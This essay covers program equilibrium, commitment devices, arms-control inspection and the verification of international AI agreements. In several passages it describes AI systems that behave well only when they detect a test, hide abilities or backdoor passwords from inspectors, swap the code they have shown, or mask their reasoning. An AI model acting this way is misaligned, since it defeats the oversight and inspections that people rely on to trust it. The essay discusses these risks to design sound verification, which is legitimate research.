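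## How can AI agents make promises that depend on each other's promises?

A shop that forgets its customers doesn't need to promise not to single them out, but forgetting can't replace a promise to disarm or to pay. Rivals would often like to make such promises in the form "I will if you will", but these can contradict each other or leave the outcome undecided. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each promise to match the other's move can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting.

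Lawmakers face the same difficulty. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there from its income tax if they live in a state with a "reciprocal" agreement, and *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) examines what "reciprocal" means. If a neighbouring state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania would have no reason to do the same. The neighbour needs a law that exempts only residents of states with a similar law, so each law has to refer to the other. Computer programs can do this naturally because one program can read another.

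### Programs that recognise their copies

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studied a game in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player can gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz used the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

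Suppose both players submit this program and the payoffs are the same as before. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, the texts differ, so B's program defects and A gets at most 1. A therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does B. They cooperate even though they play only once and nobody can punish a defector afterwards.

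The method works in other games too. The programs carry out a plan if they all match the expected text, and punish any player whose program differs, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices do. Tennenholtz proved that players can sustain any outcome their strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold them to. Some of these outcomes are very unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimum is 1, so the players could sustain a plan in which B always cooperates and A cooperates only 40 per cent of the time, which would give A an average of 4.2 and B an average of 1.2.

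R. Preston McAfee had described much the same program in 1984, and J. V. Howard in 1988. The program's weakness is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In Daniel Filan's *49* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one extra space would prevent cooperation. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", although this means the same thing. The players could agree on a text beforehand, but that is much harder if they write complicated programs independently or years apart.

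A player could also give the program a list of acceptable program texts. But someone has to choose the list in advance, and it won't include new programs that deserve cooperation. It would be better if a program could predict what another program will do, but this is difficult for arbitrary code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code, and the top three ignored it and played at random.

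### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about what programs do. FairBot's decision depends on what the other program does, so differences in how that program is written, such as extra spaces, don't matter.

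Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each one's decision seems to depend on the other's being made first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate".

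1. Suppose S has a proof. Each program can then prove that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.
2. So if S is provable, S is true. Arithmetic can prove this conditional statement from the two programs' code, without first settling whether S is provable.
3. *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955, shows that if arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
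4. S therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The surprising step is Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. Arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with the proof of L gives a proof of S, so S is true by step 2. This shows that if L is provable, S is true. That is what L means, so the argument has proved L. Since L is provable, S follows.

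FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, might have to search forever for a proof. Critch considered a version that stops after checking every proof shorter than some limit. The usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't cover this case, because a proof may exist but be too long to find. He proved a form of the theorem for limited searches and showed that two such programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if their limits and designs differ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check this kind of cooperation.

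FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements. But it also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, which earns it 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Glass describes a danger of such leniency in a similar game. Unconditional cooperators do just as well as conditional ones until a defector arrives, so nothing stops them from becoming common, and the more of them there are, the more a defector can gain. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

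### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other program and copy what it does, but two such programs would run each other forever. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) gives a simple solution: a program that cooperates with a small probability *e*, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until one of them cooperates by chance. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation. With *e* = 0.1, the chain averages ten runs, including the first. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

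If *e* is too large, the program is easy to exploit. A program that always defects against it gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*e*. This beats 3 only if *e* exceeds 0.5. But a rival can also cheat by defecting only occasionally. If the rival's program defects at random with probability *d* each time it runs, its average payoff is

3 + (3*e* − 1)*d* − (1 − *e*)*d*².

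When *d* is small, this is more than 3 for any *e* above 1/3. With *e* = 0.4, for example, a program that defects one time in six averages about 3.02. Because even this tiny gain rewards defection, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if *e* is at most 1/3. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives it as 2/3 for a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. A smaller *e* takes more computing time but lets defectors gain less.

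The same paper shows that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. The simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, so FairBot is in effect playing against a copy of itself, and Löb's theorem applies again. PrudentBot also cooperates with both, after a small change that allows for the simulating program's occasional cooperation with defectors. The people who build these programs therefore don't need to agree on the same program text, or even the same method. This improves greatly on Tennenholtz's program, which defects against all three.

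Simulation becomes harder with three players, because each program has to simulate two others. With *e* = 0.1, each run starts an average of 1.8 more, so the number of runs can grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each simulated program receives a shorter piece of it, so the process must end. These programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than the minimum the others could impose. Without shared random numbers, no programs of this kind can sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

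### How much can conditional promises achieve?

Kalai and colleagues extend the idea to any *commitment device*, which could be a program, an advertisement or a lawyer. Each device responds to the other device rather than to its final action, which avoids circular promises. If two shops each post a price of $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. In another example, a divorcing couple choose between flexible and tough lawyers. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and a tough one always fights. With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both can hire flexible lawyers and get 3. Neither gains by switching to a tough lawyer, because the other's lawyer would then fight too and the one who switched would get only 1.

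Their *commitment folk theorem* covers every two-player game with a finite number of moves. For each such game, they construct a set of devices that can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs, as long as neither player gets less than the other could hold them to. The devices are voluntary, so either player can still play the original game without committing.

The theorem also covers outcomes that the players reach by drawing lots. Suppose two players each decide whether to fight for a prize. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if neither does, both get nothing. If they decide independently and are equally likely to fight, they do best by fighting with probability 0.625, which gives each an average of about 3.1. A fair draw in which only the winner fights gives each an average of 5.

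The players can use their devices to hold this draw without a referee. Each player randomly picks a device marked 0 or 1. A wins if the numbers match, and B wins if they differ. Neither player can bias the result as long as the other picks at random. Powell objected that if a lottery were used to settle a war, the loser would fight anyway, but here the loser's device already prevents that.

Peters and Szentes object to theorists choosing the set of possible contracts to get the outcome they want. If a theorist allows only fixed promises and one specially designed reciprocal contract, it isn't surprising that the players can cooperate. Celik and Peters write in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Kalai and colleagues are among several groups that restrict the available contracts to avoid an infinite regress. Peters and Szentes instead let players write any contract in a general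 language for arithmetic. Every text in the language has its own code number, and a contract can choose an action based on the other contracts' numbers. They prove that this language already contains the self-referential contracts needed for cooperation, so the theorist doesn't have to add them.

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), the published version, gives a folk theorem for players who have no secrets from one another. When players do have private information, these contracts achieve less than a central planner could, so devices that also disclose secrets conditionally could achieve more. The objection is reasonable as a point about theory. For AI agents, though, engineers will decide which devices exist, and the harder question is whether a rival can check them.

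### Is this the code that will run?

In these models, a player can't change its program after submitting it, and the program's choice always takes effect. Tennenholtz notes that something other than the computer running the programs can carry out their decisions. In Oesterheld's example, a charity publishes the code of the AI system that manages its donations to other charities. Another charity could write a program that responds to this code. But if the first charity's director can cancel a donation with a phone call, the code alone doesn't commit the charity to anything.

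Checking a rival's code is a kind of inspection, so the formula for arms inspections applies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who passes off a fake program gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2, while one who is caught gets 1, a loss of 2. To deter cheating, the check must therefore catch at least half of all fakes. If successful betrayal brought 41 instead of 5, the check would have to catch 95 per cent. A player with a lot to lose from being cheated would want a check that catches more fakes than deterrence requires.

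A government could show its rival one program and run another. Attestation from a secure enclave would help if the hardware were secure, but it shows only which program is running on that machine. The government might keep a different AI system offline and put it in charge once the rival has disarmed. It could also replace the program it showed with a new version. The program has to stay in place for only a few seconds during a simultaneous exchange of payments, but it may have to stay for decades under an arms treaty.

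In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä raises the harder problem that an AI system could secretly change something in the outside world before it opens itself to inspection. For instance, it might hire someone to sabotage a rival's power grid the following year, and an inspector who read all of its code correctly could still miss the danger.

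### Could AI systems inspect one another?

Even if A has the right program, A may be unable to predict what it will do. Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large network, which is a serious problem for FairBot. Simulation is more practical, since A can run a network without understanding it. But B would have to hand over the whole network, and A would have to recreate the situation in which B's system will decide. If the system could tell that it was being simulated, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real situation.

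One way around this is to write the promise as code or text instead of as a neural network. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), agents express their strategies as source code, which language models then read and respond to. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the "program" could be a prompt for a language model. Two firms that used the same public model could then exchange prompts and run each other's agents. Glass's players write their strategies in plain English, and a language model decides how each strategy would treat another. Rewording a strategy matters much less than it does for Tennenholtz's program, but the model can misread the strategy. All of these methods still require owners to use the strategies they have shown to others.

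Leskelä doubts that advanced AI systems will be able to read each other easily. Today's systems are large and messy, whereas early writers on AI safety often imagined compact, elegant designs that a similar system could understand. Two AI systems with different training might also have much less in common than humans do, whose shared evolutionary history helps them judge one another's honesty. Leskelä points out that scientists still can't explain most of the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons, despite having a map of the connections between them.

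The worm may be a poor comparison. The map of its neurons shows which ones connect but not how strongly, so nobody can simply run it. If an AI system reveals its network, an inspector can run it thousands of times, including in staged situations where the system would benefit from betrayal. Leskelä also concedes that very capable systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because trusted systems can make more deals. In that case, the first advanced systems would be poor at making promises, and later ones would be much better.

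It isn't clear whether inspection or deception will improve faster. AI models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. A system that is much more capable than its inspector might also recognise staged situations or hide its intentions in ways the inspector has never considered. Mutual inspection looks most promising between systems of similar ability that can run each other freely, but rival governments may be reluctant to give each other that access.

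### Other ways to make promises credible

Inspection is only one of the ways to commit that Leskelä describes. The table lists the main ones.

| Mechanism | Why others might believe the promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | They can read the agent's code or its internal workings | Neural networks are hard to read |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system checks the agent's intentions | It may cost more than the deals are worth |
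| Network of trust | An agent they already trust vouches for the new one | It needs existing links between agents |
| Automatic device | A simple machine acts on a fixed trigger | It can't handle complicated terms |
| Delegation | A representative has goals that make it keep the promise | They have to verify the representative's goals |
| Reputation | Breaking the promise would spoil future deals | It fails when one betrayal could be decisive |

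Leskelä judges methods for making such promises by whether they work for many kinds of promise, whether they work without a particular AI design, and whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks. None clearly meets all three criteria.

Rivals could build the arbitrator together so that none of them could secretly bias it. It would need much more computing power than any of the agents it judged, and still more as they improved. That might be feasible if the rivals needed the arbitrator only during a dangerous early period, after which the most important agreements would already be in place.

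A network of trust would take fewer resources. If agents A and B share much of their design, and B and C have a long history together, B can vouch for A and C to each other. This only works if B is honest and both A and C believe that B can spot deception in either of them.

Automatic devices are easier to understand than intelligent agents. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear counterattack based on sensor readings, with little human involvement. Such a machine can deter rivals who don't trust its owner's intentions, but only if they know it exists, and Soviet leaders told outsiders little about it. Simple triggers can also respond to the wrong event. For example, unusual weather has contributed to nuclear false alarms.

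Reputation can fail in the same way as the truce between Fearon's two gunslingers. An agent might keep hundreds of small promises and still break the one that would let it eliminate its rivals, so a good record is weak evidence of what it would do when the stakes are highest.

Leskelä suggests that AI agents may find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats. A party that wants a deal has good reason to help check the other's promise, while the target of a threat can refuse to look at the evidence. Automatic devices are an exception because they are often simple enough for the target to understand without help.

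## How could compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

Much of what a treaty limits is near military secrets. An inspector who visits a base to count missiles also sees the guards, the roads and whatever else the army keeps there. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this exposure is the main obstacle to agreements that limit weapons.

They argue that inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. Suppose a deal would leave each side 10 points better off than no deal, but inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also expose military secrets. If the exposure does 15 points of harm to the inspected side, that side ends up 5 points worse off than with no deal, so it refuses. If better-designed inspections reduce the harm to 4 points,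 it gains 6 and accepts.

The rival could promise not to use the secrets, but that creates another commitment problem. If it could gain 10 by keeping the agreement and 15 by using what its inspectors saw to attack, it would attack. It would keep the agreement if such an attack gained it only 4.

Inspectors could also look at less. Suppose they have to catch 40 per cent of cheating to deter it, as in the earlier arms example, and that the harm from exposed secrets rises in proportion to the share they catch. If catching 40 per cent does 15 units of harm, the inspected side will tolerate inspections that catch only up to about 27 per cent, so no level of inspection works. If catching 40 per cent does only 4 units of harm, almost any inspections that catch more than 40 per cent will work.

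In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing except whether each side is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. Perfect inspectors would spot cheating at once, and the rival could then respond just as it would have without a deal. The need for secrecy is therefore a more basic obstacle than the temptation to cheat, at least where near-perfect inspection is possible.

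### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which concealed weapons work but also protected his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to refuse access even with no weapons to hide. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the 2003 war.

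Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It didn't want even France, which relied on a British guarantee, to find out.

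Better inspections can rescue a deal. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later settled on a narrower plan for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The plan left some room for cheating, but both sides accepted it. The sensor helped, but Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' secrecy was mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

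### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Future treaties may limit warheads as well as missiles. Inspectors would then have to tell a real warhead from a fake without learning the real one's design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to do this in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), and *Nature* published a version as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

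The paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks any nine pairs. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If each bucket held 412 and each bag 37, he counts 449 twice. He knows that the bags match, but not how many of the 449 marbles came from a bag. If Alice had rigged one pair, Bob would have had a 90% chance of checking it.

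*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure for warheads, which uses neutrons instead of marbles.

1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, for instance from a missile in active service, where a fake is unlikely.
2. The host privately prepares sets of detectors, which form bubbles when neutrons strike them. It preloads each set with a negative image of the warhead, with more bubbles where the warhead blocks more neutrons.
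3. The inspector randomly decides which set to use with the reference warhead and which with each warhead under test.
4. A machine sends the same dose of neutrons through each object into its detectors.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If the object matches the negative, every detector shows about the same total, as if nothing had stood in the beam.

Suppose the target total is 1,200 bubbles, and that at one spot a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 500. The host preloads 700 there. A fake that lets through enough to make 650 brings the total to 1,350. Random variation is only about 35 bubbles, so the extra 150 stands out. A real warhead produces a blank image, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

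A dishonest host could prepare a negative of the fake, but the inspector might then use it with the real warhead. With one reference warhead and one fake, the host has about an even chance of escaping detection in each round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth. Cheating can also expose the host's secrets, because a mismatch doesn't produce a blank image.

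Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, not on nuclear material. A matching pattern produced the expected blank image, and three of the four altered patterns stood out clearly. The fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline and needed more testing. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes another experiment, in which a filter hides an object's composition because inspectors can measure only the object and filter together.

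These methods can compare only the objects that the host presents, so they won't find a warhead hidden in a tunnel. They also need a genuine warhead for comparison.

### Checking what a computer has done

Agreements on AI development, such as a pledge between two governments not to train models above a certain size, are harder to check. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but computations leave no physical traces, as *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out. The same chips can also run a medical model one day and a weapons project the next. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives the difficulty of telling civilian from military uses as a reason for more intrusive inspection. For AI, such inspection could mean examining training data and code, which companies and armies guard closely.

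An AI inspector could read these records, release only a verdict and, unlike a human inspector, forget everything else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes such a system.

1. While the inspected state's computers run, trusted hardware makes short digital fingerprints of the data and code. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the contents, but the state can't later substitute different data without changing them.
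2. The state sends the encrypted records to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and continue to monitor. The centre checks them against the fingerprints.
3. The other state's tests run on the records inside the centre.
4. Only the agreed result leaves.

The tests may have to stay secret too. A state that knew them in advance could break the agreement and still prepare records that passed. And a test of whether a model can help design biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge.

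A single verdict of "complies" or "does not comply" reveals very little, but the answers to many questions can together reveal a secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers can be enough to locate a secret base on a map divided into a million squares. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a military AI model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A rival could learn from the result how to hide its tanks. A treaty would therefore have to limit both the number of questions and their content.

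### Who trains the inspector?

Each state would distrust an AI inspector that the other had trained. The inspecting state could train it to smuggle out secrets, and the inspected state could train it to approve any record containing a hidden password. Harack and colleagues describe a similar trick in which a model under inspection conceals a dangerous ability until someone enters a password. They are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would discover it.

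*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), a Lawfare article by the lead author of the Oxford report, argues that both sides can check an inspector's code "down to the byte". That works for ordinary software but not for a neural network. Ordinary software should therefore do as much of the inspection as possible, such as adding up computing time, and AI should handle only the questions that need judgement.

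The two states could train the AI part together on data they had both approved, and fingerprint each stage so that any later change would be detectable. Each could then test it on invented records containing planted violations. If it caught all of 300 randomly chosen violations, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it missed no more than 1 per cent of similar ones. But the joint training and tests could still fail to expose a secret password that made the AI ignore violations.

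Each state's secret tests also need checking. Harack and colleagues suggest letting neutral countries examine them, or replacing parts of a test with public code to see whether its results change. They don't claim to have fully solved the problem.

### What false alarms cost

False alarms can expose secrets even when the inspector leaks nothing. Suppose it reviews 10,000 of an honest state's computing jobs each year and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. People then have to investigate 100 false alarms a year. If each investigation exposes secrets worth 0.1, the state loses 10, which is the whole value of the deal in the first example.

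The states could add a second inspector with the same error rate and investigate only when both raise an alarm. If the inspectors' errors are independent, they would produce one joint false alarm a year, a loss of 0.1. But if each catches 90 per cent of violations, together they would catch only 81 per cent. Two AI systems trained on similar data would also probably make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

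Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could settle disputed cases inside the neutral data centre and report only a yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside. In extreme cases, the assessors might have to live in isolation for years afterwards, because their memories can't be erased. The researchers think this would rarely be workable.

### Are the records complete?

Fingerprints can show that nobody has changed a record since the hardware made it, but not that the state recorded everything. The state might run a banned project on undeclared computers or tamper with the recording hardware. Both sides would therefore have to inspect the hardware before use and monitor it afterwards.

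Counting chips would help limit what a state could hide. Suppose inspectors know a state owns a million AI chips, and its records account for all the working time of 980,000. If a banned project needs 100,000 chips for three months, the remaining 20,000 would take at least 15 months, which gives inspectors more time to notice. This assumes the state has no secret chip supply and finds no way to do the same work with fewer chips.

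Harack and colleagues propose four layers of checks. Satellites and spies would look for undeclared data centres. Security features in the AI chips would help prove what the chips were running, and separate devices on the network would fingerprint the data passing between machines. The fourth layer would be interviews and whistleblowers, but a secretive government could give sensitive work only to loyal staff or threaten workers' families.

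Harack and colleagues expect new features inside chips to take several years, because companies such as Nvidia and Huawei would have to help design them and replace existing chips. Inspectors also can't examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Network devices could use older, simpler components that both sides can check, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these devices within months. They also judged how well states could check different kinds of agreement, both in 2025 and after five years of serious work.

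| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres seems optimistic. Harack and colleagues still want a plan for a neutral data centre that could protect state secrets, better ways to inspect hardware, and evidence that secure enclaves can withstand the most capable attackers. They also have no reliable way to detect a model that hides its abilities. But they deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that states could spread AI training across many small sites and would use AI for their most secret work. A treaty that covered only large civilian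 data centres would be easier to check.

### Rules built into the chips

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and have the hardware block violations. In their proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, a secure processor monitors the information entering and leaving an AI chip. The processor can stop a training run that exceeds an agreed size or continues without a required safety test. If someone tampers with the device, the chip disables itself.

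Having a processor enforce the rules on the spot would be most useful when a violation could do irreversible harm before anyone could punish it. It would also reveal less, because the processor would not have to report what the chip was doing. But a government that gained control of the software updates might be able to disable a rival's computers. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse therefore want the design to be public and every update to require approval from an agreed number of parties.

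Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a computation followed the rules, but they still take too much computing power for most AI work. Neural networks may also have a role in arms inspections. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* explores using neural networks on encrypted data from warheads.

### What exists so far

As of late 2026, the most developed parts of an AI inspection system are those that companies built for commercial use. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support confidential computing, the technology behind secure enclaves. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on one another's private data without revealing that data.

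Harack believes companies and regulators could already use this approach widely. For example, a developer could let auditors test a model's internal workings without giving them a copy. But he thinks it would be unwise to rely on current systems to keep state secrets from the United States or China, and the recent attacks on enclaves support his caution. In April 2026, he estimated that a more complete system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

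### Better monitoring, better spying

AI could also make ordinary inspections more dangerous. Vaynman warns in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that a tool that makes cheating easier to detect may also help a rival plan an attack. She expects AI to make agreements less likely, but small satellites to make them more likely, because satellites can monitor a country without the host having to let anyone in.

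Her main concern is what she calls *demonstrable control*, the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and prove that limit to the host. A fixed camera pointed at one door is easier to limit than a human inspector, who can look around. AI makes the problem worse because the host can't tell what a rival's system might work out from details that look harmless. The rival could explain how its system works, but that might reveal its own secrets. AI also helps cheaters produce false satellite images or disguise a tank so that an automated detector classifies it as a delivery truck.

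Vaynman's argument about control still holds, though her examples of unreliable image recognition are now old. It applies most strongly to AI systems that governments run at home on whatever their inspectors bring back. A visit that would once have exposed secrets worth 4 might expose secrets worth 15 if AI can combine what the inspectors saw with satellite images and intercepted messages. An AI inspector confined to a neutral data centre is less of a threat, provided the host can verify that only the verdict leaves.

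### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

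US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

As reported, none of these statements included a way to check compliance. The incident channel could help the two governments share information, but it doesn't let either one inspect the other's computers. Human control of weapons is also among the hardest promises to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval during an inspection might attack without it after a software update.

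Older forms of inspection are disappearing too. New START, the last binding agreement that let the United States and Russia monitor each other's strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). The United States and China could probably check limits on large data centres more easily than a promise about weapons, but they would need to start building the monitoring equipment years before the limits took effect.

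## Who would enforce an agreement between powers with no court above them?

Inspectors can report that a state has broken a treaty, but they can't make it comply. If a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay and send officers to collect the money, but nobody can do that to the United States or China. Great powers keep agreements only while they expect to lose by breaking them, and that expectation can change quickly when one of them is growing stronger.

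### When one side is growing stronger

Powell showed that a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid, even if neither has any secrets. Suppose A and B have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both prizes, and A wins with probability 0.6. If they wait until next year, A's chance drops to 0.1, because B is arming quickly. A war in either year destroys 0.05 of value for each side.

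Fighting this year gives A 0.6 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.15 and B 0.4 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.75. B would rather buy A off, but it can hand over no more than this year's whole prize, worth 1. Next year, A could get only 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 by fighting, so B will offer no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 to A, which is less than the 1.15 from fighting this year, so A attacks.

Suppose both sides could bind themselves to give A 0.6 of each prize. A would get 1.2 in total and B would get 0.8, so each would be 0.05 better off than with a war. But A can see that next year B will be strong enough to keep 0.95 of the prize and, unless something binds it, will have no reason to settle for 0.4.

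The example assumes that B sets next year's terms. If A sets them, it can demand 0.15, because B would get only 0.85 by fighting. Peace is then worth 1.15 to A, the same as war. A slower shift in power would prevent the war. If A's chance of winning next year is above 0.2, B can keep the peace by giving A the first prize, whoever sets the terms. If it is below 0.1, A prefers to fight now either way.

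Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives the general rule that bargaining is sure to fail if the rising side's payoff from fighting grows by more than the surplus from peace. In the example, B's payoff from fighting grows by 0.1, from 0.75 to 0.85, which equals the surplus, so A and B are exactly on the boundary. Powell finds the same mechanism in some coups. A government of the poor can't credibly promise the rich that taxes will be low once an economic crisis has passed, so the rich stage a coup during the crisis, when they have the least to lose from one.

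Powell notes that a loan from an outside lender can help. Suppose B borrows 0.15 against next year's prize and pays A 1.15 this year. A gets another 0.05 next year, for a total of 1.2, and B has 0.8 left after repaying the loan. These payoffs match those under the binding split. But the lender has to be able to make B repay, so the enforcement problem remains, now for B's promise to the lender.

Powell acknowledges that such large shifts may seem implausible, since a state that is losing ground can usually spend more on weapons. AI could make them more common if a short lead in research brought a large military advantage. Leaders already worry about shifting power. De Guzman (2026) reports in *‘Thucydides’ Trap’* that Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could avoid drifting towards war. The "trap" is the tendency of rising and established powers to fight. It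 is named after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens.

### Giving an AI system the weapons

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI systems could enforce agreements between great powers. It credits the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end Thucydides traps. Rival powers would give an AI system control of weapons, which it would use only under rules the rivals had agreed on. In the example, the AI system would have enough force to make B hand over A's share next year.

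States have set up an enforcer over themselves before, as when the American states gave a federal government control of military force. But great powers have never had an institution they would all trust with enough force to bind them. The post argues that an AI system could offer a strong guarantee that it will follow the same rules indefinitely, which no human institution can.

To build an enforcer that both sides trust, the rivals' AI systems could train a successor together and inspect each other's neural networks. They could also keep the successor's parameters in joint custody, for instance by splitting the decryption key so that neither side could run or alter the system alone.

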